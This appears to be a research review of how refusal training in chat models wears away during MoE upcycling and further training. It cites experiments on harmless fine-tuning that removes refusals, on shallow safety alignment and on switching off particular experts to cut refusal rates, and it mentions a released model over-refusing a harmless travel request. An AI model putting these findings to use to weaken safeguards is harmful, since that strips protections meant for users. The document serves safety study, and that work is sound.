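The paper's appendix describes these measurements as deviation "during training" but does not give the training step. The zero for the fine-tuned dense model suggests a measurement before training, since fine-tuning would have changed its outputs. But SPRI's 0.12 seems too large for a correction of one part in a thousand, which suggests that SPRI had already trained for a while. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves right after conversion.

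The 99.99% difference between the Drop-Upcycling experts suggests that the team replaced much more of each expert than the recommended half. Replacing half would leave any two experts with about a quarter of their weights in common, a difference of around 75%.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues measured quality at the first step, but only in image models. Converting more layers or adding more experts per layer made the initial drop larger. Converting the layers nearest the input reduced quality more than converting the last layers or every other layer. In these models each expert chose its own tokens, so some tokens had no expert and received no output from the layer. When the selected experts' router weights were normalised, the model matched its dense parent exactly on every token that at least one expert had chosen. Adding experts would also make the drop larger in a language model that applies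 the softmax before selecting experts, but for a different reason. With two active experts and a uniform router, the layer's output falls from a quarter of the original with 8 experts to a sixteenth with 32.

In the same image experiments, a top-k router that was clearly worse at first eventually caught up with further training. But a chat model would normally recover by training to predict the next word of ordinary text, which seldom shows an assistant refusing a request, so its exam scores could return to normal while its refusals stayed damaged.

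None of these papers measured refusal immediately after conversion. Most of them started from models without safety training, so there was little to measure. An exact conversion keeps the dense model's refusals because its outputs are mathematically identical. It is unknown how much refusal is lost when a conversion cuts a layer's output to a quarter or replaces half of each expert. A lab could measure this by comparing the dense and converted models on safety prompts before any further training.

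## Training the new experts: how far the weights move

After the conversion, a lab trains the MoE on a hundred billion to several trillion tokens of text. If a chat model's refusals survive the conversion, they must also survive this training. The little evidence available suggests that this training moves the weights much further than the post-training that taught the refusals.

### How identical copies drift apart

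Training moves each weight in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the current batch of text. The gradient gives that direction and its strength. An expert gets a gradient only from the tokens that the router sends to it:

gradient for Eᵢ = Σ pᵢ(x) · g(x), summed over the tokens x sent to expert i

Here g(x) is the gradient from token x before the router weight scales it. While the experts are identical, g(x) is the same for all of them, so two copies get different updates only if they process different tokens or have different router weights. If the router assigned tokens at random, their gradients would be equal on average, and the copies would separate only by chance.

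Small differences can then grow, because the router can learn which copy does slightly better on which tokens. *Expert Upcycling* (Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which different weights lead to different routing, which leads to different gradients. Their method adds copied experts to an existing MoE rather than converting a dense model, but the copies have the same problem.

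The load-balancing loss keeps all the copies in use. When He and colleagues left it out, some experts stopped receiving tokens and the training loss levelled off early. When they gave it too much weight, it overwhelmed the next-token loss. Loss weights between 0.001 and 0.01 worked best. With 2 of 8 experts active, each expert trains on about a quarter of the tokens, so its gradient is noisier than the dense layer's. That may be why the upcycled model learned faster with batches of 4 million tokens than with 2 million, though 32 million was worse than either.

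Experts that are used equally often have not necessarily specialised. In *Router Upcycling*, Ran, Zhao and colleagues (2025) converted a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters into an MoE with eight experts and trained it on 100 billion tokens. In the last layer, the average router weights on computer code ranged only from 0.109 to 0.135, where an even split would give 0.125. When they replaced the ordinary router with several routers built from the dense model's attention heads, the weights on mathematical text ranged from about 0.05 to 0.28, and the average benchmark score rose from 43.8 to 45.8.

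In *DivMoE*, Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw nearly the opposite in their plain upcycled model, where two experts received over 60% of the tokens in one of the deepest layers. The plain copies in *Drop-Upcycling* showed both patterns, depending on how the load-balancing penalty was applied.

In the plain recipe, attention layers and embeddings change along with the experts. Some methods limit this for at least part of training. *SPRI*, for example, trains only the router and the last matrix of each routed expert for the first 10% of the steps.

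An experiment by Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, suggests that adding experts does little to protect a model's old abilities if all its parameters are then trained. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 393,000 legal and 393,000 biomedical examples. Its average score on ten general tests fell from 67.8 to 51.6 when they fine-tuned the dense model, and to 52.8 when they first upcycled it by plain copying and then trained all the parameters. Their own method keeps the original feed-forward layer as one frozen expert and trains only the router and one new expert for each subject. It preserved the model's general performance and scored 68.4 on the biomedical tests, compared with 51.0 for plain copying. The experiment used narrow fine-tuning data and a model with no safety training, but it is still a reason not to expect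 refusals to survive merely because the MoE has more room for new knowledge.

### The learning rate decides the distance

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. A pretraining run normally ends with a low rate, so a lab that upcycles the finished model has to decide whether to keep the rate low or raise it again. He and colleagues tested this on Nemotron 2B, a dense base model that had trained on 1.1 trillion tokens while its learning rate fell from a peak of 0.0002 to 0.00002. They upcycled it and trained the MoE on about 110 billion tokens in three ways:

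- at a constant rate of 0.00002
- at a rate that rose to 0.0001 and then fell to 0.00002
- at a rate that rose to 0.0002, the original peak, and then fell to 0.00002

The constant rate gave a much lower loss at first, but the model soon stopped improving. Both higher schedules eventually reached a lower loss, and their final losses were about the same.

He and colleagues then measured how far the experts had moved, using cosine similarity. If w is the list of the original weights and v the list of the new ones:

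cosine similarity = (w · v) / (|w| · |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between each expert and the original feed-forward layer, averaged over all experts and layers, stayed close to 1 at the constant low learning rate. It fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 at the raised rate.

If the new weights have the same overall size as the old ones, the distance between them is √(2(1 − cosine)) times that size. A cosine of 0.7 gives 0.77, and a cosine of 0.6 gives 0.89, so the total change to an average expert was almost as large as the original weights.

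He and colleagues suggest that the higher learning rate helps the model escape the dense model's local minimum (a setting of the weights that small steps cannot improve) and helps the experts diverge. At the low rate, the experts stayed very similar and the MoE remained close to the dense model. The low rate therefore lost much of the benefit of upcycling, though it might seem the best way to preserve refusals.

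Liew and colleagues also got better results by raising the learning rate. When they upcycled a dense model with 100 million parameters, the rate they had tuned for training an MoE from scratch worked best. Their conversion was function-preserving, but the loss still rose before it fell, so a model can get worse soon after training starts even if the conversion was exact.

### Comparing this with the effect of post-training

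For comparison, He and colleagues mention, without giving an exact figure, that Llama 2 Chat has a cosine similarity close to 1 with Llama 2. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat from the base model Llama 2 to be an assistant that refuses many harmful requests. All of that post-training, including the safety training, barely changed the cosine similarity, whereas successful upcycling lowered it to 0.6–0.7.

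Learning rates also suggest that weights move further in continued pretraining than in fine-tuning. Lou and colleagues trained their converted models on 500 billion tokens with a peak rate of 0.0005, which is 25 times the peak of 0.00002 they then used for supervised fine-tuning. The run was also much longer than a typical fine-tuning stage.

It seems reasonable to infer that post-training changes the weights only a little, and that the training that makes upcycling worthwhile changes them much more and could easily overwrite the effects of post-training. But this comparison rests on one passing remark about a model from 2023. Some newer post-training is much longer and may move the weights further. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, had 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning.

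Even with better numbers, cosine similarity could not show that a refusal had disappeared. Suppose that the final weights are:

W = W_base + S + U

where S is the change from post-training and U is the change from continued training after the conversion. U could be 40 times as long as S and still be at right angles to it, in which case everything that S added would still be in the weights. What matters is how U changes the model's response to harmful requests, and its length does not reveal that. On the other hand, S was trained to work with the original attention and feed-forward layers, all of which have now changed. It could therefore stop working without being erased.

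A more extreme example is to shuffle the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. The layer still computes the same function, but the cosine similarity between the old and new weights falls to about zero. Ordinary training does not shuffle units like this, but the example shows that low similarity between weights does not necessarily mean the behaviour has changed.

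A high similarity can also be misleading. Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat have nearly the same weights by this measure but respond very differently to a request for a nerve agent. If a change that small can add refusals, a change of similar size could remove them. A lab that upcycled a chat model at a low learning rate and found a similarity of 0.99 would still have to test whether the model refused harmful requests.

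The Nemotron measurement is also limited to the experts, so how far the attention layers and embeddings moved is unknown.

He and colleagues report that the highest learning rate did not lead to catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier abilities during new training. But they judged this by the model's loss on ordinary text, and for simplicity they had upcycled Nemotron 2B on the same pretraining data it had already seen, so they were training it on the same kind of text they tested it on. A chat model's refusals come from a separate dataset, which a run like this would not include.

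### How much training upcycling needs

A short run would also limit how far the weights move, but upcycling usually needs a fairly long one to be worthwhile. In *Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning*, Doubov, Sardana and Chiley (2024) compared upcycling with continued dense training at equal compute, using dense models with 436 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The upcycled models generally reached a lower loss, but the gains became significant only after extra training equal to about 20–40% of the original pretraining budget. For a model pretrained on 8 trillion tokens, that would be another 1.6 to 3.2 trillion.

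Dwivedi and colleagues found a similar need for long training when they doubled an MoE from 32 to 64 experts. After further training equal to a tenth of the original run, the expanded model closed 35% of the gap in loss between a 32-expert model and a 64-expert model trained from scratch. It closed 84% of the gap with half as much training as the original run, and 98% with the same amount.

The scaling law fitted by Liew and colleagues helps explain why progress is slow. For MoEs with eight experts, two of them active, their combined fit across model sizes gives α₂ = 0.085 and α₃ = 0.0008. Each doubling of the upcycling tokens therefore removes about 4.6% of the data-dependent part of the loss after a dense run of one billion tokens, and about 4.2% after a dense run of two trillion. The difference is small, but it means that the best-trained dense models, which a lab would most like to reuse,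 improve most slowly during upcycling.

Larger models need more tokens as well. Liew and colleagues applied their law to the Llama 2 models, which were trained on two trillion tokens. They estimated that the best number of upcycling tokens for a given amount of compute grows roughly with the 1.8th power of the dense model's size, so a model twice as large would need about 3.5 times as many tokens. This estimate is a big extrapolation, since the dense models they trained had at most about a billion parameters and 74 billion training tokens.

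There is also an upper limit on how long it makes sense to train an upcycled MoE, because one trained from scratch eventually overtakes it, as happened in the OLMo-1B comparison. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites that result to explain why its own training run had no compelling need for a dense checkpoint. It recommends upcycling mainly when a suitable dense model already exists and the further training will be short.

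Even a "short" run in this sense, such as the 110 billion tokens for Nemotron 2B, is long compared with most safety training.

### Does conversion beat continued dense training?

If a lab is going to spend a trillion tokens anyway, it could simply continue training the dense model. The Nemotron-4 15B experiment is the best-known evidence for converting it first. He and colleagues trained two converted versions on the same tokens as the dense model:

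| Model | Validation loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, before further training | 1.623 | 59.3 |
| Dense, after further training | 1.377 | 65.3 |
| Upcycled, 64 narrow experts, 8 active | 1.320 | 66.2 |
| Upcycled, 8 full-width experts, 2 active | 1.306 | 67.6 |

The usual comparison, 67.6% for the best upcycled model against 65.3% for the dense model, slightly overstates the benefit of upcycling, because the upcycled model runs two full feed-forward layers per token instead of one and so used more compute. The version with 64 narrow experts used about the same compute as the dense model and scored 0.9 points higher. Both gains are small next to the 6 points the dense model gained from the extra training alone.

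Lou and colleagues got a less favourable result in October 2026. They upcycled two small base models in several ways, trained each MoE on 500 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 15 tests. They also continued training the original dense models on the same data, for 540 billion tokens.

| Model | From Qwen3-1.7B | From Llama3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, no further training | 53.0 | 38.1 |
| Dense, further training | 53.4 | 38.5 |
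| Plain upcycling | 45.7 | 35.9 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 50.2 | 38.3 |
| NVIDIA's method (He and colleagues) | 51.1 | 38.7 |
| DivMoE | 55.6 | 40.8 |

DivMoE, the paper's own method, first trains four copies of the dense model on mathematics, code, science and general web text. It then slices their feed-forward layers into experts and routes each token to experts from two different copies. DivMoE was the only method in the table that clearly beat continued dense training. Plain upcycling did worse than leaving the model alone, and NVIDIA's method was 2.3 points behind the dense model for Qwen and 0.2 ahead for Llama.

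One likely reason for the disagreement is that the converted models in Lou and colleagues' experiment started out badly damaged. Before any further training, the plain upcycled Qwen model averaged 15% and the one made with NVIDIA's method averaged 20%. Random guessing would get about 17%, because eight of the tests are multiple choice or yes/no. NVIDIA's method should keep the output close to the dense model's, so the 20% average suggests that this version of it did not work as intended. Much of the later training may have gone into repairing the damage from conversion.

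The Qwen model also had less to gain from further training. Another 540 billion tokens improved the dense version by only 0.4 points, so it had probably already learned most of what it could from this data. Such a model is also a poor candidate for upcycling under the scaling law. The experiment shows that a long run on good data doesn't always repair a bad conversion, but for these reasons it doesn't overturn the Nemotron result.

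After 500 billion tokens of training, the plain upcycled Qwen model scored 56.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, down from 65.8% for the original dense model. The skill did not fully recover even though the training data included mathematics. Refusals damaged in the same conversion would have been even less likely to recover, because the data was not chosen to teach them.

### What the training text rewards

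In a typical upcycling run, the loss has two or three parts:

loss = next-token loss + λ₁ · load-balancing loss + λ₂ · z-loss

The λs are small fixed weights, and the optional z-loss keeps the router's scores from growing too large. The load-balancing loss and z-loss depend only on the router, so only the next-token loss could train the model to keep refusing. That loss trains the model to predict whatever the training text contains.

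Developers choose that text to improve capability. Lou and colleagues used a public collection strong in mathematics, code and academic writing. Ran and colleagues used a large multilingual collection, and Liew and colleagues used web pages, with separate runs on Japanese text and source code. Dwivedi and colleagues used a mixture that emphasised instruction following, logical reasoning and mathematics for their largest experiment. Instruction-following examples could even make refusals less likely if nearly all of them show an assistant doing what the user asked.

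Some web text includes conversations in which a chatbot refuses a request, so the training data may provide a small signal to keep refusing. But unless a lab deliberately adds safety examples, no part of the loss is designed to preserve refusals. A checkpoint that still refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent could have the same training loss as one that has started to explain it.

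## How further training wears away refusal in dense models

Further training can weaken refusals even when the training text contains nothing harmful. The evidence comes from dense models and from training runs far shorter than upcycling, but unlike the upcycling experiments, these studies measured refusal both before and after training.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) reported that Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo became less safe after fine-tuning on popular collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. The decline, measured with 330 harmful requests, was smaller than after training on deliberately harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be helpful might itself make them less likely to refuse. Later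 experiments have found anything from almost no damage to the loss of most refusals.

### How much damage harmless data does

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found some of the largest losses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They did the same with versions of both models that they had first given extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows harmfulness scores in per cent. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

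| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 extra | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
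| Qwen, 10,000 extra | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, 100 examples were enough to make every version answer most of the harmful requests. The extra safety training brought the starting score down to zero but gave little protection afterwards. LoRA did much less damage at first, but the damage grew with the amount of data.

Filtering out the few harmless examples that conflict most with safety would not have kept Llama safe. A harmless example conflicts with safety if its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradients of harmful examples, so that training on it partly teaches the model what the harmful examples would. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which 100 harmless examples chosen for this property raised the harmfulness score to over 70%, while 100 random ones raised it to only 13%. But when Guo and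 colleagues picked the 100 examples that conflicted least, using two different ranking methods, Llama's scores still ended up between 53% and 71%.

Random examples gave 13% in the earlier experiment and 63–83% in this one, so something besides the choice of data must matter. Part of the difference may come from how hard Guo and colleagues trained. Their learning rate was 2.5 times the one they used for the extra safety training, and Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model in that state has lost much more than its refusals, which supports the argument of *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). But general damage can't explain all of the harmfulness, because Qwen lost less than 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples while its harmfulness score rose by 56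 points.

Gentler training does less damage to refusal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, ranked harmless examples by how far each would push the weights in an unsafe direction. After they used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on 1,000 high-risk examples from Dolly, the model gave unsafe answers to 71.3% of harmful questions, compared with 2.6% after training on 1,000 low-risk examples. When they instead trained all the weights on the high-risk examples, at a tenth of Guo and colleagues' learning rate, the model gave unsafe answers to only 10.7% of the questions.

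They also followed the weights during training. They defined a "danger direction" V as the change in the weights that harmful training produces, and measured how far the model had moved along it by step t:

drift(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / |V|

Here θ₀ and θₜ are the weights at the start and at step t. In one run on 5,000 harmless examples, the drift rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while an automatic safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. In most of the other runs, the score also fell slowly at first and then suddenly. A lab that finds little change in refusal early in a run can't assume that the model will keep refusing later.

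The damage also depends on what the examples train the model to do. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless datasets did "comparatively modest" damage in their tests. Harmless examples did much more damage when they trained a model to answer requests it had tended to refuse. The model then refused fewer harmful requests too, unless it could fit the examples by learning a narrow rule about their wording. Training to reduce over-refusal could do similar damage, because it also trains a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse.

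Preference training and reinforcement learning can weaken refusal, just as fine-tuning on example answers can. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on instructions that included refusals. Preference training for general helpfulness then lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 32 points. When they instead used reinforcement learning to teach it to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the rate fell by 17 points.

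### Recognising harm without refusing

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, "routing" means the path inside a model from recognising that a request is harmful to refusing it. The term doesn't refer to an MoE router, as both models in the paper are dense. Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this path but leaves the recognition mostly intact.

To test this, they measured after each layer how strongly the model's internal state favoured words that start a refusal over words that start a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended up higher. *DataShield* (2026) similarly concludes that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general without impairing its ability to recognise harm.

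Guo and colleagues also copied the internal state after the final layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. They take this as evidence that the final layer is the main cause of the change. However, a model chooses its next word from that state alone, so copying it would restore the refusal whichever layer had caused the change.

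The ease of repair is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the harmfulness score back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. The harmful requests covered 11 categories, and ten examples seem too few to have retaught a model what counts as harmful in all of them.

### Refusal in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility to safety training mainly affecting the first few words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat started its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the team made the base model, Llama-2-7B, start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness score fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A base model has already learned from pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as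 one, so safety training only has to change the opening words.

To check whether it does more than that, they took a harmful request x with a harmful answer y, and compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at each position k:

Dₖ = KL( chat(· | x, y₍<ₖ₎) ‖ base(· | x, y₍<ₖ₎) )

The term y₍<ₖ₎ stands for the part of the answer before position k. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once an answer has started without a refusal, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

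Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets a penalty for what it would have written otherwise.

This explanation accounts for much but not all of the damage from harmless fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues made their damaged Llama models begin each answer with an apology, the harmfulness score fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples. In the version with 256 examples, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so that model often complied even after apologising.

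Training can make refusal less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that presents the safety examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe words about three times as strongly over the whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Two chat models with the same refusal rate could therefore lose their refusals at different speeds during upcycling.

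### Refusal in a few parameters

Another explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the network, so a small change in the wrong place can switch it off. Guo and colleagues tested this with the Fisher matrix, which shows how sensitive a model's answer is to changes in its weights:

F = average of g · gᵀ over a set of examples

For safety examples, g is the gradient of the log-probability of the refusal. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in which the weights can change, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the refusal is to a change in that direction. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity across the top 64 directions for refusals, and 27% for science questions. By another estimate, 8 directions mattered for refusals and 11 for science questions. Refusal is therefore more concentrated than scientific knowledge, but perhaps not by much.

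After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity of refusals rose 11-fold in the output matrix of the last feed-forward layer, while that of science answers rose only 1.2-fold. This matters for upcycling, which changes the feed-forward matrices a great deal.

A change along a single direction can slightly alter every weight in a layer, so a change limited to a few directions is not necessarily limited to a few weights. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that refusal is redundant, with several circuits, or sets of connected components, that can each produce refusals and share only some of their parts. These circuits also shifted gradually during safety training. With several circuits able to produce refusals, damage to one critical spot seems less likely to remove refusal than a broad shift towards compliance is.

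How a lab trains a model to refuse also affects how concentrated refusal is within the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse using three methods: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference training. The method changed how the models computed refusals internally. No method spread refusal over many components while also preserving general capability and keeping refusals easy to correct with small edits.

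### Elasticity: do models revert to their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that when further training disturbs a post-trained model, the model tends to revert towards what it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used so much more data. If they are right, the long training after upcycling would be especially bad for refusals.

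Their theory treats a model as a compression program, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data and D₃ the data from later training. The quantities γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. The main theorem is:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|

Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", so as the amount of later data grows, the model's fit to the safety data worsens roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, k is 1,000.

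The theorem does not apply directly to upcycling, because it assumes that D₃ is much smaller than D₂. A trillion tokens of further training data would usually far exceed the safety data. The theorem also assumes that the model learned all three datasets together, so it does not account for their order.

Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples lost their safety faster at first, and then the loss levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and those with more pretraining. But unsafe examples directly teach a model to be unsafe, so these experiments cannot show that harmless data would make a model revert.

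In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test and found no reversion. They took post-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and trained them on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. They measured misalignment with questions that offer an AI one acceptable action and one unacceptable one, such as deceiving its developers. The models' scores stayed close to their levels at the end of post-training and did not return to those of the base models. Supervised fine-tuning had used about 4 billion tokens, so the later dataset was smaller than the alignment dataset, as the theorem requires.

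This is only one training setup, and the test did not measure refusal. The models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in pretraining and post-training, so this part of the data may have disturbed them less than new text would.

Guo and colleagues' results don't look like a return to pretraining either. A model that reverted should keep the knowledge it gained in pretraining, but Llama's MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing. The timing also differs. Ji and colleagues saw a fast loss that slowed down, whereas the runs on harmless data in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* mostly showed a slow loss that sped up. Elasticity may describe what happens when someone deliberately trains against safety, but the evidence that it explains the damage from harmless data is weak.

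### Safety learned during pretraining

If refusals wear away because a lab added them late and lightly, teaching safety earlier might make them last. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on different kinds of text, gave all of them the same kind of instruction tuning with refusals, and then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems from GSM8K. The standard model's harmfulness score nearly quadrupled during the mathematics training, to 38.8%. The other models ended up as follows:

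| Pretraining text | Harmfulness score after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags that mark harmful passages | 8.4% |

Filtering out harmful text made the model less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The tags also had to be there from the start. When the team introduced them only during instruction tuning, the score after the mathematics training was about 30%.

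Pretraining of this kind may make models refuse more harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that their released model, SafeLM, refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. That paper's method, which adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text, cut a base model's harmfulness score from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in a second version.

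Tice and colleagues pretrained a model with added synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text. Before post-training, this cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without these documents made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. But all the models, with or without the documents, became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice.

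When a model sees safety text matters especially for upcycling, which adds a long stretch of training on ordinary text at the end. Lu and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already trained on 49 billion tokens and varied only the next 500 million. One copy trained on web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. After the same instruction tuning, the two refused about equally often. Preference training for helpfulness then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. Text about how AI models should behave gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusals.

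Lu and colleagues then trained two copies of the model on safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text second and by 36 points in the copy trained on it first. Another 500 million tokens of web text had therefore undone the protection.

The effect also shrank with more pretraining. The same 500 million tokens of safety text saved about 9 points after 49 billion tokens, 3 points after 504 billion and only 0.5 after 4 trillion. A lab with a heavily pretrained model would probably need far more safety text to get the same benefit. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

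### From short fine-tuning to upcycling

The most obvious reason to expect upcycling to weaken refusal more is that it involves far more training. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, Guo and colleagues' five passes through 5,000 examples would come to 25 million tokens, and an upcycling run of a trillion tokens would be 40,000 times as long. In the LoRA runs, the damage was greater with more data. Upcycling also trains all the weights and seems to move them much further than post-training does.

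However, training on web text probably removes less refusal per token than training on instruction data. Each example in Alpaca or Dolly is an instruction followed by a helpful answer, so training on it directly raises the probability that the model will start its answers by complying. Most web pages contain no such exchange, nor the markers that show a chat model where a user's message ends. Training on them therefore has a less direct effect on the first words of an answer, where much of the refusal seems to be. The difference shrinks if a lab mixes instruction data into the run, as the Qwen2 and Marco teams did in pretraining.

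Broad text is also less likely to cause the general damage that Guo and colleagues saw. Llama's MMLU score collapsed when the model was trained repeatedly on a small set of examples, whereas Nemotron-4 15B improved on MMLU after upcycling. Since web text discusses crime, weapons and fraud, training on it may even help a model keep recognising harm. If so, an upcycled model that had stopped refusing might need only a little safety training to start again.

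A larger loss of refusal still seems more likely than a smaller one, because upcycling uses so much web text, and training on web text rarely rewards a refusal. If upcycling erased the safety training, the resulting model might resemble a base model. In tests by Qi and colleagues in 2024, the Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B base models gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of harmful requests.

To measure how much of the loss of refusals comes from the text alone, a lab could train a dense chat model on the same web text without converting it, and test its refusals during training. The nearest existing experiment, by Tice and colleagues, used 728 million tokens, which is less than a thousandth of a trillion, and included no ordinary web pages.

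## Where refusal sits once there are experts and a router

If refusal in an MoE depends on certain experts, the model could start complying with harmful requests when the router sends them elsewhere, even though those experts have not changed. A dense model cannot fail this way because it has no router. How much this matters depends on whether refusal is concentrated in a few experts or spread across many, and studies disagree about that. Those studies also tested models that were safety-trained as MoEs, so they don't directly show what happens to refusal behavior copied from a dense model.

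### The case for a few critical experts

The best-known evidence that refusal is concentrated in particular experts comes from *SAFEX* (2025). *SAFEX* identified experts that seemed to control refusal in four MoE chat models, switched them off, and measured how often the models still refused harmful requests.

| Model | Experts switched off | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
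| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Refusal is less concentrated than it looks when the 12 experts are counted as 0.2% of all 6,144, because each token uses only some of the experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token, and the 12 were among those that ran most often on harmful requests. For a token that would have used all 12, switching them off replaces about 3% of its experts. The same calculation for Mixtral gives 3%. That is still a small share for a loss of about 20 points.

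In another run, which is close to a control, the team chose 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a simpler statistical procedure. Switching them off lowered refusal by only 7 points, so it matters which experts are missing, not just how many. But the 15 were not a random sample, so it remains unclear how much refusal would fall if the model lost 12 busy experts picked at random.

Even without the 12 experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B refused more than 70% of harmful requests. Either other experts took over or much of the refusal came from elsewhere in the model, which would fit the redundant refusal circuits that *SafeEvo* found.

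*SAFEX* also separates experts that recognise harmful content from experts that control the response. Simple classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better when trained on the outputs of the recognition experts than on those of randomly chosen nearby experts. Guo and colleagues drew a similar distinction in dense models, where fine-tuning removed refusal but left recognition mostly intact.

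Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show that a lab can put safe behaviour into a minority of experts, but not that ordinary safety training does so. They made OLMoE safe against a set of jailbreaks by training selected experts, then returned 10–15% of the experts in each layer to their original weights. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to 31%, but only to 92% when they returned the same number of random experts. Their method had trained only experts selected in the same way as that 10–15%, so returning those experts to their original weights mostly undid the training.

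### The case that refusal is spread out

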